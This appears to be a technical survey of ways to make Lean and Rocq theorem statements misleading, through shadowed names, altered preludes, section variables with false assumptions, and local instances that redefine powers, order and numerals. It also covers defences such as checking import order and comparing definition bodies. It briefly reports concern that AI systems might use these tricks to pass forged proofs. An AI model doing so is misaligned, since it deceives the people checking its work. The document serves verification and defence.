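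Lean's *About: invalidField* gives the example `(4 + 2).suc`, which causes an error because the environment does not contain `Nat.suc`. Any file can make that expression valid by declaring `Nat.suc`, with whatever definition its author likes. Lean also prints function applications in dot form by default, so `Nat.half Nat.zero` appears as `Nat.zero.half`, which doesn't show which namespace supplied `half`.

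An author can also change the meaning of an existing dotted expression. In one of the manual's examples, `Username` is defined as `String`, and `adminUser` is the username "admin". To process `adminUser.any`, Lean looks for `Username.any`. There isn't one, so Lean unfolds `Username` to `String` and uses `String.any`, which tests whether any character meets a condition. If another file then declares a `Username.any` that always returns true, `adminUser.any (· == 'z')` becomes true, although "admin" has no z. Lean reports no clash, because `Username.any` is a new name. When a structure extends others, as many in Mathlib do, Lean similarly searches its namespace before theirs.

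Dot notation and ordinary function application can refer to different functions. *feat: make dot notation be affected by export/open* (kmill, November 2024) changed Lean so that it looks up the function in a dotted expression from the root namespace, taking account of `open` and `export` but not the enclosing namespace. By that rule, if a file defines `Paper.Nat.gcd`, then inside `namespace Paper`, `Nat.gcd m n` uses the new function but `m.gcd n` still uses the library's.

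A dot can also simply be part of a constant's name. The Lean Language Reference explains that Lean prefers the longest name that matches, which allows this:

```lean
def N : Nat := 4
def N.succ : Nat := 0

theorem successor_is_zero : N.succ = 0 := rfl
```

Most readers would take `N.succ` to be the successor of 4, but here it is a separate constant with the value 0.

### An altered prelude

Every Lean file imports the prelude by default, so an ordinary file can't declare a second `False` in the root namespace. A file can opt out by starting with the keyword `prelude`. The manual reserves this keyword for Lean's own source code, but that is an instruction to authors, and Lean does not enforce it. With the keyword in place, something like this should compile:

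```lean
prelude

inductive False : Prop where
  | intro

theorem contradiction : False := False.intro
```

The full name of this constant is `False`, and the environment contains no other `False`. The symbol `¬` kept its meaning when a file defined `Demo.False`, but here the author has to declare `Not` and `¬` again, and they will refer to the new `False`.

This trick is hard to use with Mathlib. The file can't import the ordinary version, which would bring in the original `False` and cause a clash. A swindler would have to rebuild Mathlib on the altered prelude, and any library proof that relied on the original definition might stop working.

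An altered `Nat` can mislead a reader, and it can also lead a proof checker to accept a contradiction. For speed, Lean's kernel evaluates functions such as `Nat.add` with a fast arithmetic library, as The Lean Language Reference notes. This is safe only if the results agree with the definitions. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, from a collection of tests for proof checkers, supplies a `Nat` that breaks this agreement. A recursive function on the natural numbers normally computes its value at n + 1 from its value at n, but the recursion rule of this `Nat` always returns the starting value. A checker that uses correct arithmetic for specific numbers and the false rule for variables can then derive a contradiction. The checker nanoda accepted the resulting proof of `False` until its developers fixed the checker.

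This failure concerns Pollack's question of whether something is a theorem at all, whereas the fake `False` above is a valid definition with a misleading name. Another checker, lean4lean, guards against such changes by testing whether the prelude's primitive definitions are as expected, according to Lean's page on it. Joseph Myers asked about an "adversarial prelude" in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion that Rute (2025) opened, and Comparator now requires both files it compares to import the default prelude.

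### Comparing the bodies of definitions

A judge could compare the full names of all the statement's dependencies with a list from a trusted library. This would expose the zeta function that always equals 1, because the real one depends on far more constants. It would miss a forged `Nat.Prime` with `n ≤ 2` if the trusted library used the textbook definition, with `2 ≤ n`, because both definitions use exactly the same constants in a different order. The types would also match, as would the printed theorem statements, even with every name written in full.

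The judge therefore has to compare the body of each definition, then the bodies of the definitions it uses, and so on down to the prelude. Comparing only the body of `RiemannHypothesis` would miss a forged `riemannZeta`.

Lean's module system can make the body of a definition harder to see. In a file that opts into it, a public definition has a private body unless the author exposes it. Proofs inside the module can still unfold the definition, but files that use an ordinary `import` can't. An author could define `RiemannHypothesis` as `True` in such a module and prove it there, and importers would see only its name and type, `Prop`. The command `import all` gives access to the private part, but by default only within the same package. A tool that compares definitions has to load the private data as well.

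Comparing bodies will also flag some legitimate redefinitions. Mathlib defines `Nat.Prime` through a general notion of irreducible elements, so a private textbook definition with the correct `2 ≤ n` has a different body but the same meaning. Its author can give the private version another name, import Mathlib and prove that the two are equivalent. No such proof exists for the version with `n ≤ 2`, which counts 1 as a prime and leaves out 3.

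## Section variables that take a familiar name or add an assumption

Most of the fakes so far are constants, so a judge can compare their definitions with the library's, but a section variable has no definition.

A section in Lean is the part of a file between the commands `section` and `end`. The `variable` command declares names that the theorems in a section can share, so mathematicians don't have to start every lemma with "let x and y be natural numbers".

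```lean
section
variable (x y : ℕ)

theorem add_swap : x + y = y + x := Nat.add_comm x y
end
```

Lean finds `x` and `y` among the section variables and silently adds them to the theorem as arguments, so the full statement is `∀ x y : ℕ, x + y = y + x`. According to The Lean Language Reference, these arguments go before the theorem's own, in the order the file declares them. A `variable` line applies until the end of its section or namespace, or to the end of the file if it is outside both. Like a `namespace` line, it can be far above a theorem it changes.

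### A variable named π

Lean checks section variables before namespaces when it looks up a name. After `variable (Prime : ℕ → Prop)`, `Prime` therefore means an arbitrary property of natural numbers for the rest of the section, even if the file imports Mathlib's `Prime`.

Mathlib's full name for the number π is `Real.pi`, and the symbol `π` stands for it only in files with `open Real` or a similar line. Lean would reject `variable (π : ℝ)` in those files because `π` is already a symbol there, but in any other file `π` can be used as a variable name.

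Naming a variable `π` is not enough to prove something false about the number 3.14159…, because a theorem about the variable holds for every real number, including `Real.pi`. The same argument covers `Prime`. `Prime 4` was provable for the toy `Prime` because its author chose the meaning, but if `Prime` is a variable, the proof has to work for every meaning, including the usual one.

The argument breaks down if the variable's type leaves out the familiar object:

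```lean
import Mathlib

variable (π : ℚ)

theorem pi_rational : ∃ q : ℚ, (q : ℝ) = π := ⟨π, rfl⟩
```

In this theorem, `π` is a variable that stands for any rational number. Its type, `ℚ`, acts as a hidden assumption that excludes `Real.pi`, which is proved irrational in Mathlib. The theorem looks like a proof that π is rational only because the variable has the same name. Lean converts the variable to a real number so that the two sides of the equation match, and the proof uses `π` itself as the fraction.

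### Assuming that π equals 3

An author can also state the assumption outright:

```lean
import Mathlib

variable (π : ℝ) (h : π = 3)
include h

theorem pi_rational : ∃ q : ℚ, (q : ℝ) = π :=
  ⟨3, by simp [h]⟩
```

Now `π` has the right type, and the theorem's own lines look like a claim about the usual π. The full statement is that for every real number π, if π = 3, then π is rational. This is true, and the proof gives 3 as the fraction. Applying the theorem to `Real.pi` would require a proof that `Real.pi = 3`, which doesn't exist.

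The assumption is consistent, since the number 3 satisfies it. The theorem wouldn't mislead anyone if the variable were named `x` instead of `π`.

A contradictory assumption works without a misleading name. Mr Proof (2024), in *I accidentally proved 2=3*, asked how to detect "fallacious" proofs like this one:

```lean
variable (a : 2 = 3)

theorem proof : (2 = 3) := a
```

Other users replied that the proof was fine, because he had proved that if 2 = 3, then 2 = 3. One of them, Vincent Beffara, concluded that it is safer not to declare assumptions as variables. Strictly, this example falls outside the four conditions, because every name in it has its usual meaning. It belongs here because a line above the theorem misleads the reader in the same way, and because an assumption that nothing can satisfy lets an author "prove" any statement.

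### Which variables a theorem receives

When Mr Proof wrote his file in June 2024, a theorem received any variable that its proof used. Lean 4.11.0 changed this in September 2024. Under the rules in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.11.0 (2024-09-02)* (2024), a theorem receives a section variable only in these cases:

- The theorem's statement mentions the variable.
- An `include` command lists it, and no later `omit` command removes it.
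- Another variable that the theorem receives mentions it.
- It is an instance argument (written in square brackets and filled in by Lean's instance search) that mentions only variables the theorem receives.

So editing a proof can no longer change the theorem's statement. The release notes give two other reasons. Tactics such as `induction` can't include a variable by accident, and a future version of Lean could check a proof while processing the declarations after it.

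Mr Proof's file now needs the line `include a`. Without it, `a` isn't available inside the proof. Cīrulis (2025), in *How to set hypotheses with `variable` command correctly?*, had this problem with an honest geometry exercise. He declared the right angle between two vectors as a variable called `right_angle`, and Lean reported the name as unknown because the theorem's statement didn't mention it. Kyle Miller told him to use `include`.

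The `include h` line in the π example is a clue to the reader, but an author can avoid it with an instance argument. Mathlib's type class `Fact` wraps a statement so that instance search can find a proof of it. Number theorists use it to assume that p is prime, for example. If the file declares `variable (π : ℝ) [Fact (π = 3)]`, every later theorem in the section that mentions `π` receives the assumption without an `include` command. Lean 4.11.0 also came with an option, `deprecated.oldSectionVars`, that restores the old behaviour for people updating old code. In versions that have this option, a file that sets it doesn't need `include` either.

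Lean's warnings about included variables are mostly unhelpful here because they flag variables the proof doesn't use. In an example from The Lean Language Reference, a file assumes that a property holds for 0, that it holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, and that it holds for 15. The theorem that the property holds for every number receives all three assumptions, but Lean warns only about the one for 15, because the proof doesn't use it. In the π example, the proof uses `π = 3`, so Lean gives no warning.

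An `include` line applies to every theorem in the rest of the section, so a careless forger could still be caught when other lemmas that don't use `h` produce warnings that name it. The forger can avoid this by turning the warning off with one option, or by putting the variable and the theorem in a separate small section.

### Fact False

An instance argument can also assume a contradiction directly:

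```lean
import Mathlib

variable [Fact False]

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n :=
  (Fact.out : False).elim
```

The theorem looks like Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Every name in it has its usual meaning, but the proof derives the conclusion from the assumed `False`.

Whether this compiles depends on when Lean adds an instance argument to a theorem. According to the manual's description of the `variable` command, Lean adds one if it mentions only variables that the theorem receives. `Fact False` mentions no variables, so it meets this condition, and every theorem after the `variable` line would receive it even though no statement refers to it. The main text of the same chapter describes only instance arguments that mention a variable Lean has already added, which would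 exclude `Fact False`. The release notes give the rule more exactly and agree with the description of the command, so Lean probably does include `Fact False`.

An author doesn't have to rely on this. With `variable (n : ℕ) [Fact (n < n)]`, the false assumption mentions `n`, so Lean adds it to a theorem about `n` under either description.

The same test sometimes excludes legitimate assumptions. In *New variable behaviour*, Sönne (2024) reported that an old proof stopped working while being updated for Mathlib. The proof needed an instance argument that mentioned a map `f`, but the lemma's statement didn't mention `f`, so Lean left the assumption out. Kim Morrison advised moving it into the statement. In the same discussion, Patrick Massot said that Lean users discourage explicit arguments in `variable` lines because such arguments make it harder to see from the source how to use a lemma.

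Definitions still follow the older rule and receive any variable that their bodies use. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) lists variables as a concern when comparing a submitted theorem with a reference version, and notes that they affect definitions even more than theorems. For instance, if the reference has a placeholder for a definition's body, filling it in can add arguments that the placeholder version didn't have.

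In December 2025, Rute returned to the subject while discussing how an AI system might exploit quirks of Lean to make a proof look believable. He wrote that the trick could range from a real soundness bug, at the sophisticated end, to something "as simple as some inconsistent variables put before the theorem". He added that such tricks had been rare so far.

### Names that nobody declared

Lean can create a variable that the file doesn't declare. If a statement uses a name that Lean can't find, Lean may turn the name into an implicit argument, which Lean normally works out when someone uses the theorem. Programmers like this because they can write `List α` without declaring that `α` is a type. Lean's *Auto Bound Implicit Arguments*, an older description of the feature, limits it to single lower-case or Greek letters. The Lean Language Reference's *Headers and Signatures* explains that it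 now covers longer names too by default.

Such variables often come from typing errors. In the manual's example, someone defines a type `Answer` and then writes `Asnwer` in the header of a function. Lean treats `Asnwer` as a new variable that could be any type, and the eventual error message is about something else.

By the documented rules, this short file should also compile:

```lean
import Mathlib

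theorem pi_rational : ∃ q : ℚ, q = π := ⟨π, rfl⟩
```

The file has no `open Real`, so `π` has no meaning when Lean reaches the theorem. Lean makes it an implicit argument and infers from the equation that it must be a rational number. The theorem then means that every rational number equals some rational number. A beginner who forgot `open Real` could easily write the same statement, and might be surprised at how short the proof is.

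Two options control this behaviour, and the manual for Lean 4.20 lists both as on by default. Turning off `relaxedAutoImplicit` limits automatic variables to names made of one character, optionally followed by digits, so Lean rejects `Asnwer` but still accepts `π`. Turning off `autoImplicit` makes Lean report both as unknown identifiers. Mathlib turns it off for its own files, but a project that imports Mathlib needs its own settings. Neither option affects names declared with `variable`, so the earlier example with `variable (π : ℚ)` would still compile.

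Lean doesn't create an automatic variable for a name that is applied to an argument, so `Prime n` causes an error if no `Prime` exists. A name that stands alone, such as `RiemannHypothesis`, can become a variable if the file lacks the import that defines it. But `theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis` would then mean that every statement is true, which nobody could prove without a further assumption.

### What the printed type shows

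The command `#check` prints a theorem's full type, including the arguments that come from section variables and automatic ones. For the version that assumes π = 3, it prints:

```lean
pi_rational (π : ℝ) (h : π = 3) : ∃ q, ↑q = π
```

Everything before the last colon is an argument that someone has to supply before they can use the conclusion. In the other versions, `π` appears there with the type `ℚ`, and in the Goldbach example the printed type includes `Fact False`. An author can't hide these arguments by moving the `variable` line further up the file, because Lean stores them as part of the statement. (Rocq adds section variables to a definition's printed type only after the section ends, and Isabelle's locales can also hold assumptions that theorems share.)

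Hovering over the theorem's name in the editor shows the same type. Kyle Miller recommended both methods in *does the `variable` keyword also create proofs?* (Cozzi, 2025). Cozzi was puzzled by a tutorial that declared the transitivity of a relation as a variable and then used it as though it were proved. Another user explained that the variable was only a hypothesis, and that anyone who used the theorem would have to prove that hypothesis. Miller added that the list of hypotheses available inside a proof also shows what the theorem assumes.

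`#print axioms` doesn't list these assumptions, because they are arguments of the theorem and not axioms. In the discussion that Mr Proof started, Mark Fischer showed the opposite case by declaring `2 = 3` with `axiom` instead of `variable`. `#check` then printed only `proof : 2 = 3`, while `#print axioms` revealed the assumption, so a reader needs to run both commands. The Lean community's guidelines don't mention section variables, and a theorem that assumes `Fact False` could pass their item on axioms.

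The extra arguments also make the theorem harder to use elsewhere. A `variable` line has no effect on other files, as Johan Commelin told Mr Proof. If the proof in Baliuka's `EvilStuff` depended on `Fact False`, the short wrapper that states `RiemannHypothesis` would not compile, because Lean would find no instance of `Fact False`.

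## Local instances that change operators and numerals

A `variable` line has no effect outside its file, but an ordinary `instance` declaration also applies in every file that imports the one containing it. An instance can change the meaning of arithmetic symbols, which a shadowing name can't do. For example, a new instance can give the `+` in `∀ a b : ℕ, a + b = b + a` another meaning without shadowing any name.

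### How Lean finds the meaning of a ^ n

For natural numbers `a` and `n`, the elaborator turns `a ^ n` into this term:

```lean
@HPow.hPow Nat Nat Nat inst a n
```

The three copies of `Nat` are the types of the base, the exponent and the result, and `inst` stands for an instance. The symbol `^` always means `HPow.hPow`, which applies whatever function `inst` contains. The elaborator searches for `inst` again each time someone types `^`.

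The Lean Language Reference's *Basic Classes* describes Lean's classes for exponentiation. `HPow` lets the base, exponent and result have three different types. `Pow` is simpler: the result has the same type as the base, and Lean can build an `HPow` instance from a `Pow` instance. So to change the powers of natural numbers, an author only has to supply an instance of `Pow Nat Nat`, which requires a function that takes two natural numbers and returns one. Lean doesn't require a proof that this function performs repeated multiplication.

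Often several instances fit. According to Lean's *Instance Synthesis*, Lean prefers the one with the highest priority, or the most recent if there is a tie. Inoue (2025), in *why `priority := low` is not needed?*, found a case that this rule doesn't explain. One instance counted the arguments of a function type, and a later one returned 0 for every type. By the rule, Lean should have used the later instance, but the result for `Nat → Bool → String` was still 2. Jovan Gerbscheid explained that among instances of equal priority, Lean tries more specific ones before more generic ones, and only then considers declaration order.

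An author can change which instance Lean uses by setting a priority. The default is 1000, and the keyword `high` stands for 10000, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Instance Declarations*. In a small test, Inoue (2024) declared two local instances for the same symbol, one giving it the value 0 and the other 1. Lean used the later one, but when Inoue marked the earlier one `high`, Lean used that instead.

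Lean stops searching once it has found an instance that works. This assumes that instances are what the manual calls "morally canonical", meaning that any instance Lean finds should be as good as any other, but nothing enforces this. Lean can't simply forbid a second instance, because legitimate libraries often provide several routes to the same operation, and the differences between those routes are normally harmless. Isabelle is stricter and allows only one instance of a class for each type.

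### Where an instance applies

The author also controls how much of a project a new instance affects:

- A plain `instance` applies to the rest of the file and to every file that imports it, directly or through other files.
- A `local instance` applies until the end of its section, namespace or file.
- A `scoped instance` applies inside its namespace and wherever someone opens that namespace.
- An instance among a theorem's own arguments, such as `[Pow Nat Nat]`, applies only to that theorem and takes precedence over the global ones.

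The manual illustrates the last rule with pairs of numbers. A global instance adds them in the usual way, so (1, 2) + (5, 2) should be (6, 4). Inside one function, a local instance makes every sum (0, 0), so the function returns (0, 0).

An instance argument is harmless by itself. A theorem that starts with `[Pow Nat Nat]` holds for every operation of type `Nat → Nat → Nat`, including the usual power, just as a theorem about a variable `Prime` holds for every property. To cheat, the author needs a further assumption, for example that all powers equal 1. `#check` would print both the instance argument and the assumption.

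A `local instance` is better for a forger because it can sit in a short section around one theorem, while the rest of the file uses ordinary powers and looks sound. The theorem still uses the fake power after the section ends, because its kernel term already contains the instance. In October 2025, Rute listed the exploits he knew of, and the first was changing the meaning of notation with local instances.

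Scoped instances are also easy to overlook because the line that activates them looks familiar. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Type Classes* explains that `open scoped Foo` activates the instances in `Foo` without making its names available. Mathlib files often have lines like this near the top to switch on some notation, so readers are used to skipping them.

The command `attribute [instance]` turns an existing definition into an instance, and `attribute [-instance]` switches off a library instance, so searching the file for lines that begin with `instance` won't find every case.

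### Fermat's Last Theorem with every power equal to 1

The Lean community's warning about Fermat's Last Theorem takes only a few lines to carry out. Lee (2025), in *Cheating at proofs using multiple instances*, posted a version on New Year's Day that starts like this:

```lean
instance : Pow Nat Nat where
  pow a n := 1
```

The function ignores its inputs and returns 1. The instance has the default priority, no instance could be more specific, and it is newer than anything the file imports, so from here on `a ^ n` means 1 for natural numbers. Lee didn't name the instance, so Lean generates a name from the class and the type. A reader can't tell from the manual's example of such a name, `instBEqNatWrapper`, whether the instance is sensible.

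Lee's next step is a lemma:

```lean
@[simp]
theorem Nat.pow_eq_one (a n : Nat) : a ^ n = 1 := rfl
```

The power unfolds to 1, so `rfl` proves the equation. The tag `@[simp]` adds the equation to the simplification rules of the tactic `simp`, which will now replace any of these powers with 1.

The last part is the theorem itself, given here with some of the variables renamed. (`example` is Lean's keyword for a theorem without a name.)

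```lean
example (x y z n : Nat) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hn : 2 < n) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := by
  simp
```

This is the usual statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. `simp` turns the inequality into 1 + 1 ≠ 1 and finishes with ordinary arithmetic.

The proof doesn't use any of the three hypotheses. It would also work for n = 2, where the real claim is false because 3² + 4² = 5². To avoid this, an author can define `pow a n := if n ≤ 2 then Nat.pow a n else 1`. Squares then have their correct values, and the proof needs the hypothesis that n is greater than 2, as a genuine proof would. Yakov Pechersky raised this possibility in his reply to Lee, saying that he would trust the library a little more if it also contained a correct theorem about Pythagorean triples, unless the power behaved properly only for an exponent of 2.

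Lee thought the trick would be much harder to spot in a long file with the instance far from the theorem, and could imagine someone doing it by accident. Lee also distinguished it from the familiar problem of a wrong definition, because the power operation has a correct definition but is "also defined incorrectly". A reader who looks up powers in Lean's library will find the correct definition and may conclude that the statement is fine. But the statement's meaning depends on which instance it contains, and the printed version shows only `a ^ n`. Lee's workaround was to have Lean trace its instance search for important theorems.

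### Writing Nat.pow in full

Lee also gave a version of the theorem that this method can't prove. It replaces the symbols with named functions, so the conclusion becomes:

```lean
Nat.add (Nat.pow x n) (Nat.pow y n) ≠ Nat.pow z n
```

`Nat.pow` is a constant with its own definition. It takes two numbers and no instance, so the elaborator has no instance to infer, and a new `Pow Nat Nat` instance doesn't affect it. Lean also rejects a second definition with the same full name.

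Lee wrote that `Nat.pow` can't be redefined. Local instances can't change its meaning, but a new `Paper.Nat.pow` could still capture the name inside `namespace Paper`. A statement that has to resist both local instances and name capture would need `_root_.Nat.pow`, which most people would find tedious to read at length.

### A zero that means one

Numerals also get their meaning from an instance, as the one-element `Demo.Nat` showed. Matt Diamond replied to Lee with an instance that changes one numeral:

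```lean
import Mathlib

instance : OfNat Nat 0 where
  ofNat := 1

example : (1 : Nat) = 0 := rfl
```

Diamond's instance is more recent than the library's and also more specific, since it covers only 0 while the library's covers every numeral. The `0` in the last line therefore means 1, and `rfl` proves that 1 equals 1. Other numerals keep their values, including `10`, because Lean reads it as a single number and not as a 1 followed by a 0.

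Nobody can derive a contradiction from this, because Diamond's equation uses a different zero from the one in Lean's library theorem that 1 is not equal to 0.

An author can even change which type a bare numeral belongs to. Lean reads unannotated numerals as natural numbers because of a default instance with priority 100, and a file can declare a stronger one:

```lean
inductive Dot where
  | only

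@[default_instance 200]
instance (n : Nat) : OfNat Dot n where
  ofNat := .only

theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3 := rfl
```

By the documented rules, Lean should now read 2 and 3 as elements of `Dot`. That type has only one element, so they are equal. The theorem's line contains only two numerals and an equals sign.

### Which symbols an instance can change

The *Standard Classes* chapter of the introductory book *Functional Programming in Lean* and the manual's *Basic Classes* together cover most of the symbols in everyday use.

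| Typed text | Class that supplies the meaning | Can a new instance change it? |
|---|---|---|
| `+`, `-`, `*`, `/`, `%`, `^` | `HAdd`, `HPow` and similar classes | Yes |
| `0`, `1`, `2` and other numerals | `OfNat` | Yes |
| `<`, `≤` | `LT`, `LE` | Yes |
| `>`, `≥` | None of their own | Only together with `<` and `≤` |
| `∣` (divides) | `Dvd` | Yes |
| `max`, `min` | `Max`, `Min` | Yes |
| `==` | `BEq` | Yes |
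| `=`, `≠` | None | No |

A local instance can't change the meaning of the equals sign, because `Eq` has one definition for all types and its only arguments are a type and the two terms to compare, as in the kernel statement of `double_eq`. An author can still use a local instance to change what the expressions on either side mean.

Unlike `=`, Lean's `==` compares two values and returns `true` or `false`, and programmers use it as they do in Python. Its class, `BEq`, has no laws, so an instance can make `2 == 3` return `true`. Lean has a separate class, `LawfulBEq`, for types where `==` provably agrees with `=`.

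A changed `<` can be more useful to a forger than a changed power, because it can make a theorem's hypotheses impossible:

```lean
instance : LT Nat where
  lt _ _ := False

theorem fermat (x y z n : Nat) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hn : 2 < n) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := False.elim hn
```

No number is less than any other under this instance, so the hypothesis `2 < n` is `False` and anything follows from it. The statement uses ordinary powers, so a reader who has heard of Lee's example and checks the exponentiation will find nothing wrong.

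Lean uses the same search for coercions, the conversions it inserts when a term has one type and the context needs another. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 declares a coercion that lets people write a list where Lean expects a set. An author could instead declare one that sends every list to the empty set, and the statement as written would contain no symbol for it. However, Lean shows coercions when it prints a statement, so the tutorial's `s ∪ [2, 3]` is printed as `s ∪ [2, 3].toSet`.

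Some classes prevent this because their instances must contain a proof. For example, `if p then a else b` depends on an instance of `Decidable p`, which contains a proof of either `p` or `¬p`, so an author can't supply the wrong answer without proving it.

### Library lemmas that stop working

Someone who accidentally declares a second power operation will probably notice soon. Every library theorem about powers contains the instance that Lean used when elaborating it. In Mathlib this is normally the power operation that the library registers for every monoid (a structure with an associative multiplication and an identity element), according to its documentation on the search site LeanSearch. When a user tries to apply such a theorem to a power with a different instance, Lean checks whether the two operations match. If one of them always returns 1, they don't, and Lean can't apply the theorem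 even though the user's expression looks exactly like the one in it.

This can happen even when both operations are correct. In 2020, Lean 3 had one power operation for natural numbers in its core library and another for monoids in mathlib. The two always gave the same value, but their definitions multiplied in a different order at each step. Nale (2020), in *Monoid power instead of nat power*, asked how to get the monoid version, because `^` kept resolving to the other. Kevin Buzzard replied that the problem came up often, and that Nale could write `monoid.pow` explicitly or use a lemma that the two powers are equal. Mario Carneiro preferred to delete the core library's instance. Lee's instance has no such lemma, because the two powers are different.

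This side effect protects well against accidents but hardly at all against fraud. Lee's proof needs no library lemma about powers, only the one that Lee wrote. If a forger does need the library for other parts of the file, a `local instance` can keep the fake definition out of those parts. Anyone who then tries to use the theorem elsewhere will find that Lean rejects it as a proof about ordinary powers, but someone who only reads the theorem will not find out.

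### The order of imports

In Lee's discussion, a participant using the name Number Eighteen worried that if a language model produced an enormous proof and a checker accepted it, readers couldn't easily tell whether it contained a trick like Lee's. Number Eighteen also worried that training on such proofs could produce "an expert scammer". Ruben Van de Velde suggested defining the conclusion outside the purported proof, as Mathlib does with `FermatLastTheorem`, and checking that the proof has that type. Mathlib's definition is already a finished term containing the correct instances, so a later instance can't affect it.

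Johan Commelin added a warning the next day that the imports have to go the right way round. Suppose a judge writes this file:

```lean
import PurportedProof

def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : Nat, 0 < a → 0 < b → 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

If `PurportedProof` contains Lee's instance, every power in the judge's own definition equals 1. The judge typed the right statement, but Lean elaborated it in an environment that the proof's author had prepared. The instance could also be in a helper file several imports away because, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Attributes*, a global declaration takes effect whenever a file imports its source, even indirectly.

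Commelin gave two safe arrangements. The file with the proof can import the file with the statement, or a new file can import both:

```lean
import Statement
import PurportedProof

theorem checked : FermatStatement := purported_proof
```

Here `Statement` contains the judge's definition and doesn't import the proof. Lean has already fixed the meaning of `FermatStatement`, and it will reject a `purported_proof` that is only about Lee's powers.

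The third file has to refer to the statement by name. If the judge retyped the formula there, with its `^` and `<`, Lean would search for instances again and could find the ones from `PurportedProof`. The wrapper in Baliuka's scenario avoids this because its statement is the single name `RiemannHypothesis`. In a file that imports untrusted code, a name is safer than the full formula, even though the formula looks more transparent.

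Lean's newer module system makes instances less likely to leak into other files by accident. *Mathlib has moved to the new module system* (Morrison, 2025) announced the library's switch on 19 November. In a file that uses the system, declarations are private by default (The Lean Language Reference, *Visibility*), so an instance reaches importing files only if its author marks it `public`. The statement of a public theorem can't depend on a private instance. A forger can still write `public instance`, which makes the instance's body available to every importing file. In files that don't use the system, an instance still reaches every importing file by default.

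## Name reuse in Rocq, Isabelle, HOL Light and Agda

In Lean, an author who wants a second `False` has to put it in a namespace. Rocq needs no such wrapper, because every file is already a module and its name becomes part of the full name of each constant in it. This is a complete Rocq file:

```coq
Definition False := True.

Theorem contradiction : False.
Proof. exact I. Qed.
```

`I` is the standard proof of `True`. The usual `False` has the full name `Corelib.Init.Logic.False`, while a new `False` defined in `Paper.v` is `Paper.False`, so the two don't clash. According to Rocq's manual, a definition needs a name that is not already in use, but this applies only within the same module. A second `Definition False` in the same file causes the error "False already exists".

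### What Rocq prints

The Rocq manual gives the example `Definition nat := bool`. After that line, `nat` means the booleans, and Rocq prints the type of `0` as `Datatypes.nat`. According to a source code comment reproduced in OCaml's *package rocq-runtime*, Rocq prints a constant using the shortest name that still refers to it. Since `nat` now refers to the new definition, Rocq has to print a longer name for the library's type.

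By the same rule, an interactive session with the fake `False` should go like this, with Rocq's answers in the comments:

```coq
Check contradiction.
(* contradiction : False *)

Print Assumptions contradiction.
(* Closed under the global context *)

Locate False.
(* Constant Top.False
   Inductive Corelib.Init.Logic.False
     (shorter name to refer to it in current context is Logic.False) *)
```

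Rocq uses `Top` in place of the file name when the script hasn't been saved. `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms, parameters and variables that a theorem depends on, and "Closed under the global context" means that there are none. `Locate` shows that `False` has been redefined, but a reader needs a reason to run it on such an ordinary name.

Rocq also has a flag, `Printing Fully Qualified`, that makes it print every name in full. It is off by default. The better-known flag `Printing All` removes notations and shows implicit arguments, but the manual doesn't list full names among its effects, so a fake `False` would probably still print as `False`. `Print All Dependencies` lists every constant that a theorem uses, including those that only the proof needs. The list would include the fake `False`, but probably under its short name unless `Printing Fully Qualified` is on.

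The notation `~ P` keeps its usual meaning even when a file redefines `False`, because the library's `not` refers to the original `False`. The same is true of `¬P` in Lean.

### Imports that shadow without a warning

Lean reports an ambiguity when two opened namespaces supply equally suitable meanings for `sqrt`, but Rocq uses the most recent import. In Coq's official tutorial *Basic library files and modules management*, one module defines `foo` as 42 and another defines it as `true`. After the second `Import`, `foo` means `true`, with no error or warning. Importing the first module again changes it back to 42. A forger who has to work around `open Real` in Lean can leave the corresponding import in a Rocq file and override its `sqrt` with a later import.

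Shadowing often happens by accident. Rocq's library has a `length` for lists and another for strings, so importing `String` after `List` makes `length` refer to strings. In *Hack to avoid getting String.length instead of List.length*, Krebbers described a development where some combinations of imports caused this, although none of the imports he tried did so alone. The stdpp library at one point declared `length` as a notation for `List.length` to avoid the problem. It later reordered its own imports so that the list version comes last, and added a test that queries `length` after each of three imports. Accidental shadowing usually causes a type error here, since a list is not a string, but someone doing it to deceive would choose a definition with the right type.

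A partly qualified name in Rocq can still be shadowed. The tutorial has two outer modules that each contain an inner module `ABC`. After importing both, `ABC.alice` comes from the second and `ABC.bob` from the first, because only the first has a `bob`. So checking where one `ABC` name comes from doesn't establish where another does. By the same rules, an author can create a module `Logic` with its own `False` and take over the name `Logic.False`. The full name `Corelib.Init.Logic.False` can't be taken over this way, because Rocq always reads a full name as the constant that has it.

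That protection depends on which files Rocq loads. A command-line option maps a logical prefix such as `Stdlib` to a folder, and according to the manual, Rocq searches a project's local folders before the installed ones. Someone who controls the build settings could therefore substitute a library file whose constants have the expected full names. `Locate Library` would expose the substitute by printing the file's path. Rocq also rejects a compiled file that depends on a different version of a library from the one already loaded, so the person making the substitution may have to recompile much of the library.

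### A module that hides its definitions

A Rocq module can have a module type, a list of names and types that it promises to supply. Other code sees only what the list contains. This makes it possible to hide a false definition from `Print`:

```coq
Module Type CLAIM.
  Parameter RiemannHypothesis : Prop.
  Parameter proved : RiemannHypothesis.
End CLAIM.

Module Zeta : CLAIM.
  Definition RiemannHypothesis := True.
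  Definition proved : RiemannHypothesis := I.
End Zeta.
```

After `Import Zeta`, `Check proved` gives `proved : RiemannHypothesis`. In the manual's example of a sealed module, printing a hidden constant shows its type but not its body, so `Print RiemannHypothesis` should show only that it is a proposition. The assumptions report should list no assumptions, because the module contains a proof. Only the source text shows that `RiemannHypothesis` is defined as `True`.

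### Sections and instances in Rocq

Rocq's *Sections* describes a section as a naming scope with declarations that other commands in it can use. Here is Mr Proof's theorem in Rocq:

```coq
Section Demo.
Variable h : 2 = 3.

Theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3.
Proof. exact h. Qed.
End Demo.
```

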